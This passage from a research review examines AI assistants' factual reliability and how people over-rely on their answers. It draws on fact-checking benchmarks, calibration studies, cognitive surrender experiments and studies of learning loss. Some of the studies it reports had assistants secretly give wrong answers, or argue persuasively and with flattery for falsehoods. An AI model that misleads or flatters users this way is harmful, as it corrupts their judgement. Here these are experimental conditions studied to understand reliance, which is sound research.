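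Two features of the design may have made the assistants look worse. Each prompt asked the assistant to favour the broadcaster's own material, for example "Use DW sources where possible" for the German broadcaster DW. Ordinary users rarely ask for that, and the instruction may have encouraged the kind of strained sourcing that the graders marked down. The graders also worked for organisations that want more control over how AI companies use their journalism, which is a good reason to have outsiders regrade a sample, though it doesn't make the grades wrong.

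The BBC published an earlier round of the study in February 2025. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. The broadcasters do not appear to have repeated the study in 2026, so the latest figures describe assistants from mid-2025. Given that rate of improvement, it is doubtful that the figures apply to current assistants.

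### Verdicts on political claims

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested whether models reach the same verdicts as professional fact-checkers. They gave 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 more than 6,000 claims that the American site PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They scored each model by macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for the six labels.

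Standard models without web access scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. Models that reason step by step before answering scored just 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35, but Gemini models did worse with search and hardly ever cited a page.

The low scores on the six-point scale understate how useful the models are to someone who only wants to know whether to believe a claim, because a model that answers "False" when PolitiFact chose "Mostly false" gets no credit. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier test in which GPT-3 was right about nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims when the only options were true and false, although its accuracy on individual labels of the full scale ranged from 10% to 47%.

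Scores rose as high as 0.90 when the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's own articles. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the correct summary was among the top six results 98% of the time, so a model needed only to find the matching claim and copy its label. The researchers conclude that the models are limited mainly by access to the right information rather than by their reasoning, which is a stronger conclusion than the experiment can support.

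A platform can still pass on a sound verdict when a professional has already checked the claim and the platform finds the article. GPT-4o with search linked to the matching PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers. A rumour that started this morning won't have such an article yet. DeVerna and colleagues did not test breaking news, but they expect performance on it may be worse.

The researchers also examined which sites the GPT models cited. Most had high NewsGuard ratings, and they leaned left, even without PolitiFact. The left lean may be due to a bias in the search system, or because more of the highly rated sites have left-leaning audiences.

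### AI summaries in search

*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) used Media Bias/Fact Check to score the sites that search services cite. The credibility of the cited sites differed significantly between services, and services that drew on more varied sources tended to cite more credible ones. The paper compared only a few services, so variety may not explain the difference. Each score also covers a whole site, so it doesn't show whether the cited page supports the claim.

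In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on false stories to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and were less likely than the search engines to spread them uncritically.

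The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the chatbots, so a good result for a company's chatbot doesn't guarantee a good result for its search summaries. The summaries also reach people who never chose to consult an AI, and they seem to discourage people from checking sources. Şimşek, in *Safeguarding access to reliable information in the age of AI*, cites research in which users were nearly twice as likely to follow source links when Google's AI Overviews were absent.

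Every question in the NPR test contained a falsehood, so a system that rejected every premise would have had a perfect score. The Sapienza results suggest that in some models, wrongly rejecting good information is at least as common as accepting falsehoods. An audit can detect this error only if it includes questions whose surprising premise is true.

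## Testing why people accept an answer

The harm a model's errors do depends on how people respond to them. Testing this requires experiments in which people receive both correct and incorrect advice and decide what to do with it.

### How to measure reliance

In a well-designed experiment, a participant answers a question alone, sees the platform's answer, and then answers again. The first answer matters because someone who already agreed with the advice hasn't shown any reliance on it. For cases where the participant's first answer differs from the platform's, the researcher calculates the percentage of right advice the participant accepted and the percentage of wrong advice they rejected. Reliance is appropriate when both percentages are high.

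Overall accuracy can't replace these two figures. Suppose three people each get advice on 100 yes-or-no questions, where rejecting the advice means giving the opposite answer.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Accuracy if 80% of advice is right | Accuracy if 50% is right | Accuracy if 95% is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 100% | 0% | 80% | 50% | 95% |
| Ben | 95% | 20% | 80% | 58% | 91% |
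| Cara | 77.5% | 90% | 80% | 84% | 78% |

When 80% of the advice is right, all three score the same, although Ann believes every error and Cara catches nearly all of them. Ann's accuracy falls as the platform gets worse, but Cara does worst of the three if it improves, because she still rejects almost a quarter of the right advice.

Signal detection theory separates a person's sensitivity, which is how well they tell right advice from wrong, from their general willingness to accept advice. With H as the share of right advice accepted and F as the share of wrong advice accepted:

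d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity is d′, and a d′ of 0 means someone accepts right and wrong advice equally often. Willingness is c, and a negative c means they lean towards accepting. Ben has a d′ of 0.80 and a c of −1.24, while Cara has a d′ of 2.04 and a c of 0.26. Higher sensitivity is always better, but the best level of willingness depends on how often the platform is right and how bad each kind of mistake is. A warning that makes people reject more advice, both right and wrong, raises c without changing d′.

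*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) lists 18 experiments on how people respond to AI errors, and only one has both sensitivity and response bias as outcomes. The paper also separates three things that studies tend to conflate: scepticism (noticing that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it), and reliance (letting it affect the decision). Nearly all the studies measure only reliance, so the other two have to be inferred. But a person can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and miss the error, and these failures would need different remedies.

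### Fluency, stated confidence and length

Writers on this subject mention fluency more than any other cue, but there is little direct evidence about its effect in AI answers. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had evaluators grade answers from several models over three rounds. The evaluators often confused correctness with relevance or consistency, and as the tasks became denser they relied more on form, so well-written errors passed as credible. However, this was a small evaluation by a research team, and the tasks and scoring sheets changed between rounds. A controlled test would present the same true and false claims in smooth and clumsy prose and compare how often readers accepted them in each.

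Other research measures the text but not how readers respond to it. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, compared 75 argumentative texts by language models with 150 by people. The models' texts had more rhetorical force than their evidence supported. They also contained about twice as much "performed hesitancy", meaning phrases that sound uncertain but don't tie the doubt to any evidence. If that holds generally, a reader who takes hedging as a sign of care will often be misled. But the prompts may have caused some of the difference, because they told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty, while the human texts were mostly published essays written without that instruction.

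The evidence on stated confidence and length is much better. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and asked them how likely each answer was to be right. Some questions were multiple-choice items from school and professional exams, and others were trivia. Most participants knew too little to judge the content, so they had to go by how the model wrote. The researchers also obtained each model's own confidence from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, which users normally don't see.

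The researchers looked for two gaps, described by UC Irvine (2025) when the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. One, the calibration gap, is the difference between how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy and how well people's confidence in the model matches that accuracy. To measure each mismatch, the researchers grouped answers by confidence and averaged the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. For example, if people are 90% confident in a group of answers and 60% are right, that group is off by 30 percentage points. People's confidence matched the models' accuracy much less well than the models' own confidence did, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because people were overconfident.

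The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the models' internal confidence and people's confidence distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The measure is how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% by chance. It was 75% to 78% for the models and 59% to 60% for people.

The discrimination gap is the stronger finding. The researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People who had learned from experience that chatbots are usually right would look overconfident on these questions, even if their confidence suited everyday ones. This problem doesn't affect discrimination, which depends only on whether people trusted the right answers more than the wrong ones.

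In a second experiment, the models opened their answers with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and people's confidence closely followed the wording. The researchers also varied the length of the answers. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while answers that gave only the choice and the level of certainty had about nine. Longer answers made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none.

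Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, and both gaps narrowed. But on the multiple-choice questions, where participants also gave their own answers, their accuracy didn't improve. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. When a model's wording reflects its uncertainty, people can tell when to doubt its answer, but those who know nothing about the subject also need another source to consult.

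### Conversational manner and citations

McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes a Penn State experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. The researchers told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one prompt from a prepared set, received false information, and rated the chatbot's credibility. Those who used a highly conversational version found the information more credible than those who used a plainer one, even for extreme claims, such as that ginger can beat chemotherapy against cancer. This difference doesn't mean that most people believed the information. Because every answer was false, the experiment also can't show whether a conversational style weakens people's judgement or makes all information more believable, including good advice.

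The researchers also gave participants one of four verification options: a small icon warning of possible errors, a button they had to click to continue, a button they could click if they wished, or nothing. Users who could verify the information were more sceptical, but trust fell only among those who clicked, and the icon alone did not lower it. People who click an optional button may have had doubts already, so the compulsory button gives better evidence that checking itself lowers trust. Nearly half of users checked when they had the choice, whereas very few people open the links in ordinary AI summaries, which shows how much easier checking becomes when a tool does the searching.

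*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared participants who talked with an assistant that argued for a wrong answer with participants who saw only a line stating that answer. All of them had started out confident and correct. The conversation persuaded 42% of participants, compared with 17% for the single line. The conversation contained arguments as well as a friendly manner, so the difference can't be attributed to manner alone. Flattery in the assistant's first message was associated with about two and a half times the odds of persuading the participant, but it was not randomly assigned.

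Citations seem to affect reliance differently from explanations. Blanchard and colleagues found that source citations are associated with less reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations can increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike. They suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation makes it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. But citations can also reassure people who never open them, and Oliveira and colleagues found that plausible-looking references sometimes hid distortions. Blanchard and colleagues also cite a study in which a source-focused measure made people more sceptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of particular falsehoods. This looks like a change in willingness to accept answers, not in sensitivity to whether they are true. A decisive experiment would attach supporting and irrelevant links to both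 true and false answers. If people trusted the irrelevant links just as much, they would be responding to the presence of a citation rather than its content.

### The cognitive surrender experiments

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran the best-known tests of what people do with wrong answers from AI. They add AI to the division of thought into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2), treating it as a System 3 outside the brain. They distinguish offloading, in which people use AI to support their own reasoning, from what they call cognitive surrender, in which people adopt its answer with minimal scrutiny. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave gives using a calculator as an example of offloading, because the person still directs the reasoning.

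The three experiments and a small online replication involved 1,372 people and 9,593 answers. Participants solved seven puzzles from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind first. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants with AI could consult GPT-4o as much as they liked. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short, confident explanation.

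In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the assistant. Those working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the assistant got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty. They opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. People with the assistant were more confident in their answers (77.0% compared with 65.3%), even though about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. Their confidence didn't fall significantly when they happened to get more faulty answers.

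In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. The table shows how often people who opened the chat followed its answer, and the d′ and c calculated from those rates.

| Condition | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Sensitivity (d′) | Willingness (c) |
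|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 | −1.14 |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 | −0.76 |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 | −0.52 |
| Experiment 3, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 | −1.00 |
| Experiment 3, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 | −0.81 |

People readily accepted advice in every condition and were mostly poor at telling right advice from wrong. The time limit lowered accuracy on unaided puzzles from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the chat at least twice, accuracy under time pressure was 71.3% with right advice and 12.1% with wrong advice. Right advice therefore more than made up for the lack of time, but wrong advice made accuracy much worse. Sensitivity appeared lower under time pressure, but the difference was not statistically significant.

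Payment and feedback roughly quadrupled sensitivity and changed willingness much less. People rejected more than twice as much wrong advice and accepted slightly more right advice, so they hadn't simply become suspicious of the assistant. They still followed most of the wrong answers. Shaw and Nave introduced payment and feedback together, so their separate effects are unknown. Across the three experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its errors, while those who enjoyed effortful thinking or scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to.

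The figure of 79.8% overstates the harm done by wrong advice, because many people would have given the planted wrong answer anyway. People opened the chat on 52.8% of the puzzles where it would have given wrong advice. If an unopened chat has no effect, the whole 14-point fall in accuracy comes from those puzzles. As a rough estimate, then, wrong advice replaced a right answer in about 27 of every 100 consultations. By the same reasoning, right advice replaced a wrong answer in about 46 of every 100.

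Some of this behaviour was probably not surrender, also because of how it was classified. Of the cases in which people consulted a faulty assistant, Shaw and Nave counted 73.2% as surrender because the person followed the wrong answer, and 19.7% as offloading because the person overrode it and answered correctly. These labels depend on the person's final answer, not on how much the person thought. A participant who worked hard on the puzzle, reached the same wrong answer independently and then saw the assistant agree would count as having surrendered. Recording people's first answers before they saw the advice would distinguish such cases from surrender.

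### The break-even point

Suppose that a share p of the assistant's answers is right, and that the effects in the first experiment stay fixed at a 25-point gain from right advice and a 15-point loss from wrong advice. The average change in accuracy is then 25p − 15(1 − p). It is zero when

25p = 15(1 − p), so p = 15 ÷ 40 = 37.5%

Above that level, the assistant helps on average. The assistant in the experiment was right about half the time, and people who had access to it scored about 51% overall, compared with 46% for those working alone. An evaluator who looked only at overall accuracy would have approved an assistant whose errors people followed four times out of five. If the assistant were right 90% of the time, the average gain would be 21 points.

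Most platforms answer ordinary questions correctly far more than 37.5% of the time, so by this calculation it is better to use them. But the more exact figures from Shaw and Nave's experiments show that the effects change.

| Condition | Accuracy alone | With right advice | With wrong advice | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Experiment 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
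| Experiment 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

People who had payment and feedback handled advice best, but they needed a more accurate assistant to benefit from it. They did so well alone that they had less to gain from right advice and more to lose from wrong advice. The 53% break-even figure is uncertain because each person in the third experiment solved only one puzzle alone, and the margin of error on that score allows anything from about 34% to 71%. The principle is still general, since an expert who is right 95% of the time can gain at most five percentage points from advice and can lose far more.

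The calculation also treats every answer as equally important. If believing a false answer does ten times as much harm as gaining a right answer does good, the condition becomes 25p = 150(1 − p), and the break-even accuracy rises to about 86%. That weighting may be more realistic for someone asking whether to stop a medicine. The relevant p is the platform's accuracy on the questions people actually rely on it to answer.

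Passing the break-even also doesn't show that reliance is appropriate. Ann, who accepts everything, gains from any platform that is right more often than she is, but she still believes all its errors. A fair comparison would also let people without AI use the web. Blanchard and colleagues cite a medical study in which members of the public who consulted leading models identified conditions less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people using their ordinary resources.

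### Saying "I don't know"

The Cognitive Reflection Test experiments measured right and wrong answers, but a careful person sometimes declines to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) reports five experiments on suspending judgement, with 3,132 participants. Quattrociocchi and Capraro are also two of the three people who made the epistemia argument. Each participant got six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details rarely described in online text so that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always get them wrong.

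In the first experiment, people suspended judgement on 36% of the questions without AI and on 6% when they could consult the model. In a replication that used stored wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. The second experiment also asked for confidence, which averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it when no money was at stake. The share of right answers fell from 28% to 10%. Consulting the model must have led some people to get questions wrong that they would otherwise have got right, because those who could consult it answered more questions and still got fewer right.

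The last three experiments offered some participants 10 cents for a right answer, took away 10 cents for a wrong one and paid nothing for declining to answer. These stakes made people consult the model a little less and get more answers right when they had it. In the third experiment, where a reminder of the payments accompanied every question, the stakes raised suspension from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with it. The fourth experiment displayed the model's answer automatically, much as a search engine shows an unrequested summary. Suspension was 1% without stakes and 7% with them, compared with 35% and 39% for people who had no AI.

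The fall in suspension may have been sensible delegation. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it can't have been, because the advice was almost always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Under these payments, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, so a person who believed that chatbots are usually right about films had good reason to answer. Without stakes, there was no penalty for a wrong guess. In the second experiment, people without AI who had money at stake got 33% of the questions right and about 46% wrong, so they too would have earned more by declining more often.

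The experiments still show that people who could have recognised their own ignorance stopped reporting it once they saw an answer, and that their confidence rose far more than the answers justified. Since almost all the advice was wrong, the experiments couldn't measure how people respond to correct advice. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether suspension of judgement falls as far when the AI is usually correct. Newer models would also have made fewer of these errors. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed the hardest question but often answered the others correctly.

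### What people learn from repeated errors

Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn how far to trust an assistant as they use it. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an advisor. On the first four, a helpful assistant always argued for the right answer and an unhelpful one always argued for the wrong answer. On the fifth, the assistant disagreed with whatever the participant had said. The researchers had instructed the assistant to persuade, so these experiments differ from cases where an assistant makes an ordinary mistake.

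In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the assistant persuaded 95% of those who had the helpful version and 61% of those who had the unhelpful one. In the second experiment, 128 students got no feedback, and the figures were 90% and 89%, so four wrong answers in a row made almost no difference when students didn't find out that the answers were wrong.

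These percentages are high partly because the fifth question was one the participant had felt least sure about. In the first experiment, about 40% would have switched by chance. The third experiment, with 420 students, made persuasion harder by using the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. With feedback, the helpful assistant still persuaded 67% of participants in conversation, while the unhelpful one persuaded 21%, which was not significantly above chance. Without feedback, the helpful assistant persuaded 38% and the unhelpful one 48%, but the difference was not statistically significant. So people can learn to distrust a bad assistant after only four questions, but they need someone to tell them when it is wrong.

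A fourth experiment, also with feedback, compared GPT-5 with human advisors. Across all five questions, participants ended up choosing the model's answer 83% of the time and the human advisor's 65% of the time, including cases where they had agreed from the start. On the first question, before participants had seen how either kind of advisor performed, 83% of those who disagreed with the model switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those who disagreed with a human advisor. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these assistants starts high and falls with bad experience. They had expected people to start out wary and gain trust through good experience.

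People were somewhat sensitive to the quality of the arguments. Jones and colleagues pooled the questions on which an assistant's record couldn't explain the result. They estimated that someone 90% confident in their first answer was about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a true claim than a false one, compared with about one point for someone 50% confident. This sensitivity therefore came mainly from what people already knew, and they often know little about the subjects on which they ask for a verdict.

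### Whether it was reasonable to believe the answer

The most serious objection to these experiments is that the researchers took a tool people had reason to trust and secretly broke it. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time, and a user is 60% sure of a different answer to a two-choice question. If their errors are independent, the chance that the assistant is right is

(0.95 × 0.40) ÷ (0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.60) = 93%

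Under these assumptions, a person should accept the assistant's advice whenever its reliability is higher than their own confidence. A person who does this and accepts a wrong answer planted by an experimenter has reasoned well but been unlucky. Shaw and Nave agree that surrender is not inherently irrational and can be the best policy where a system is statistically superior.

This accounts for much of the behaviour but not all of it. A person who followed that rule would not become more confident because an explanation was longer, if the extra length didn't help them identify right answers. They would also adjust after seeing errors. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people with payment and feedback could see that about half of the advice was wrong, yet they followed 58% of the wrong answers. They got 63.3% right with the assistant available, compared with 64.2% alone, so it didn't help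 them. However, they had only six puzzles to learn this from, and might have done better with sixty. To judge how reasonable people are being, experimenters would need to ask them how reliable they think the assistant is before it gives any advice. Experimenters could then tell whether people are wrong about its reliability or respond wrongly to the advice given what they believe.

People could accept answers less often or more often in daily life than in these experiments. Steyvers and colleagues told people answering trivia not to look anything up, and Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside aids, so some of these acceptance rates are for people who weren't allowed to check. At home, people can open a link or ask a friend, and they often know something about the subject. But they also get less feedback than the participants who learned to distrust a bad assistant.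 Someone who asks for a recipe can cook it and see whether it was any good, but someone who asks whether a health site is reliable may never find out if the answer was right. That puts them closer to the students who trusted the unhelpful assistant as much as the helpful one.

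## Testing whether people know as much as they think they do

People can accept an answer without believing that they understand it. A man who asks a platform whether a website about blood pressure is reliable may knowingly take its "yes" on trust. But if he reads the explanation and wrongly concludes that he could now judge such sites himself, he has an illusion of knowledge. This can harm him even if the verdict was right, because he will see less need for help with the next site. Shaw and Nave found that access to an assistant raised people's confidence during a task, but to test for an illusion of knowledge, researchers have to ask people what they think they know and then have them demonstrate it.

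### Rate, explain, rate again

Rozenblit and Keil devised the classic test in 2002 (described in Gaviria and Corredor, 2024, *Understanding, fast and shallow*). Participants first learned what shallow, partial and deep understanding look like on a seven-point scale. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener, and then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of them work. Next they answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

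People rated their understanding of mechanisms about half a standard deviation lower after trying to explain them. This overestimate, called the illusion of explanatory depth, was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. One possible reason is that people mistake knowing what a device does for knowing how it works, whereas trying to name a capital immediately shows them whether they know it.

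The fall in ratings is an imperfect measure of the illusion. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (2023), Meyers, Gretton and colleagues had 240 people explain one device and then rate again how well they understood all six devices on their list. Ratings also fell for the five devices they hadn't explained. In later experiments, trying to explain how a zipper works made people less sure they knew how snow forms. Failing at one explanation seems to make people feel less knowledgeable in general, so researchers who use this test on AI users should also grade the explanations.

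### What searching does to self-rated knowledge

People also seem to count what they have only looked up as their own knowledge. beSpacific's *Searching for Explanations* summarises nine experiments on this that Fisher, Goddu and Keil reported in 2015. People who had searched the web for explanations then rated their knowledge higher on unrelated questions than people who hadn't searched. According to the abstract quoted by Information Literacy (2015), this held when the researchers controlled for time and content. Those who had searched also expected their brains to be more active while they answered the unrelated questions, which makes it less likely that they were rating what they could do with the internet's help.

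*Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) replicated the effect in four experiments. In the last one, participants did no searching but saw a list of search results with short previews before they read the explanations. They were as confident as people who had searched. Eliseev and Marsh suggest that the previews made the explanations feel familiar. AI platforms often give an answer with no such list, so their effect on self-rated knowledge could be weaker. However, a fluent answer could itself create the same feeling of familiarity.

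Mattes and Pieschl (2022) point out in *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks* that Fisher and colleagues didn't measure how well people could explain anything. Mattes and Pieschl had 166 people answer questions such as why Swiss cheese has holes, once with the internet and once without. Afterwards, people overestimated the quality of their answers by 0.55 points on a seven-point scale when they had used the internet and by 0.25 points when they hadn't. The difference is small and statistically significant only on a one-sided test.

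Participants' overestimates were smaller when they knew the marking scheme, so some of the apparent overconfidence was a disagreement about what makes a good explanation. The experiment also tested a different claim from Fisher's, because participants could use the internet while writing and so were judging an answer produced with help rather than what they knew unaided.

### Four ways to measure the gap

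The simplest measure of overconfidence is

overconfidence = mean confidence − share of answers that are right

A positive result means that people overestimated how well they did. If the AI was available throughout, this measure doesn't show whether people learned anything, so researchers combine it with other measures.

| Measure | What the participant does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | States a confidence for each answer, or estimates a total score | Mixes trust in the AI with belief in one's own knowledge if the AI is available |
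| Unaided performance | Answers new questions with the AI removed | May reflect lost motivation as well as lost learning |
| Delayed recall | Takes an unaided test days or weeks later | Misses the ability to apply what one remembers |
| Quality of explanation | Explains the subject in their own words, for blind marking | Depends on the marking scheme |

Suppose Mia answers 20 questions alone and another 20, equally hard, with a chatbot.

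| | Right answers | Right answers she expects | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 9 (45%) | 10 (50%) | 5 points |
| With the chatbot | 14 (70%) | 18 (90%) | 20 points |

When Mia worked alone, she expected to make ten mistakes and made eleven. With the chatbot, she expected two and made six. She got five more answers right, but she underestimated her mistakes by four instead of one, which quadrupled her overconfidence and matters because she is unlikely to check an answer she feels sure of.

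A third test, a week later and without the chatbot, would show what she learned. If she expected to score 75% and scored 45%, she would have become more confident without learning anything. If she expected 60% and scored 60%, she would have learned something from the chatbot, and her earlier overconfidence would have been in its answers rather than in her own knowledge.

### Better scores and worse self-assessment

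Real results can look much like Mia's. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the US Law School Admission Test. AI use raised scores by about three points, but participants overestimated their scores by about four. According to *The ChatGPT confidence gap*, participants typically expected 17 right answers and got about 13, an overestimate of 20 percentage points. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes two experiments with some 500 participants, half of whom used AI. The researchers promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation for the overestimates.

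People who knew more about AI judged their own performance less accurately. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that knowing more about AI made their judgments worse.

AI can't explain all of the four-point overestimate, because people also overestimate themselves without it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* notes that most non-experts overrate their abilities at a wide range of tasks. The participants were also judging a score they had achieved with AI, and someone who wrongly thinks the chatbot solved 17 problems may still judge accurately how many they could solve alone.

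*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) came closer to testing understanding. Its 85 participants, mostly students, each used either an ordinary chatbot or one of three versions designed to make them think. They learned an academic concept, rated their understanding and answered an open question, which a researcher marked. Users of the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5 but averaged 1.90 marks out of 3. Users of the version that prompted them to explain the concept back rated their understanding lower, at 4.32, but averaged 2.36 marks.

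On a common scale of 0% to 100%, the gap between rating and mark is about 28 percentage points for the ordinary chatbot and 4 for the explain-back version. The conversion is rough, but the result fits Rozenblit and Keil's work, since people discover that they can't explain something when they try to. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes the opposite process, in which instant, fluent answers remove the signs of difficulty that normally prompt people to check their understanding.

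With only about 21 people per version, the differences in marks on this first task were not statistically significant. On a harder logic puzzle, users of a version that gave guided hints did significantly better than users of the ordinary chatbot. Every participant used some kind of chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether an ordinary one is worse than a textbook or a web search.

### Learning less, and noticing it

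Melumad and Yun ran seven experiments in which 10,462 participants learned about a topic from either a language model or a web search and then wrote advice for a friend (summarised in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, 2025). They theorise that people learn more deeply when they have to find and combine sources themselves, even if a model's summary contains the same core facts.

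In a further test, 1,501 readers rated the advice without knowing how its writers had researched it. They found the advice based on a language model less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025). The difference remained when the model's answers included links. In that version, only about one in four of roughly 800 people clicked any of the links, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*.

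These participants seem to have known that they had learned less. In *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, Melumad explains that those who used a model reported shallower learning themselves. This fits poorly with the epistemia account, on which users mistake a plausible answer for knowledge. People who know that they understand a subject only shallowly can still decide to read more.

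The size of the loss in ordinary life is uncertain. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice. People with a real decision to make might question a chatbot for longer. The advice participants wrote may also leave out things they knew.

### Taking the AI away

School mathematics gives a clearer measure of learning, because pupils can practise with AI and sit an exam without it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. The trial involved four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classes, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils practised with a plain GPT-4 chatbot and others with a tutoring version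 that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions.

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%, according to the abstract in Downes.ca's *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. In the exam, pupils who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who never had AI. The tutor avoided much of this harm. A pupil or teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both were working.

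In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss after a single short session. They asked adults to solve fraction problems and gave some participants a GPT-5 assistant that already had the solutions, then removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of those three problems, while the control group solved 74%.

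That gap was probably too large. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, which removed many weak participants from the control group but few from the AI group, where the assistant could supply the answers. In the second experiment, with 585 people, they instead based exclusions on an unaided test at the start. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 but remained statistically significant.

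The result also varied with how people used the assistant. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. The groups had started with similar scores, but people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated from the start. Those people also skipped more of the final problems. Nobody lost money for answering wrong or skipping a problem, and people with more at stake might have kept trying.

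The best-known study of this kind is the MIT Media Lab's 2025 essay-writing experiment, by Kosmyna and colleagues. *A Narrow Review of the Research on AI’s Negative Impacts*, by alexbaxter1, reports that brain recordings showed the weakest connectivity in the group that wrote with a language model, and that most of that group couldn't quote accurately from their own essays.

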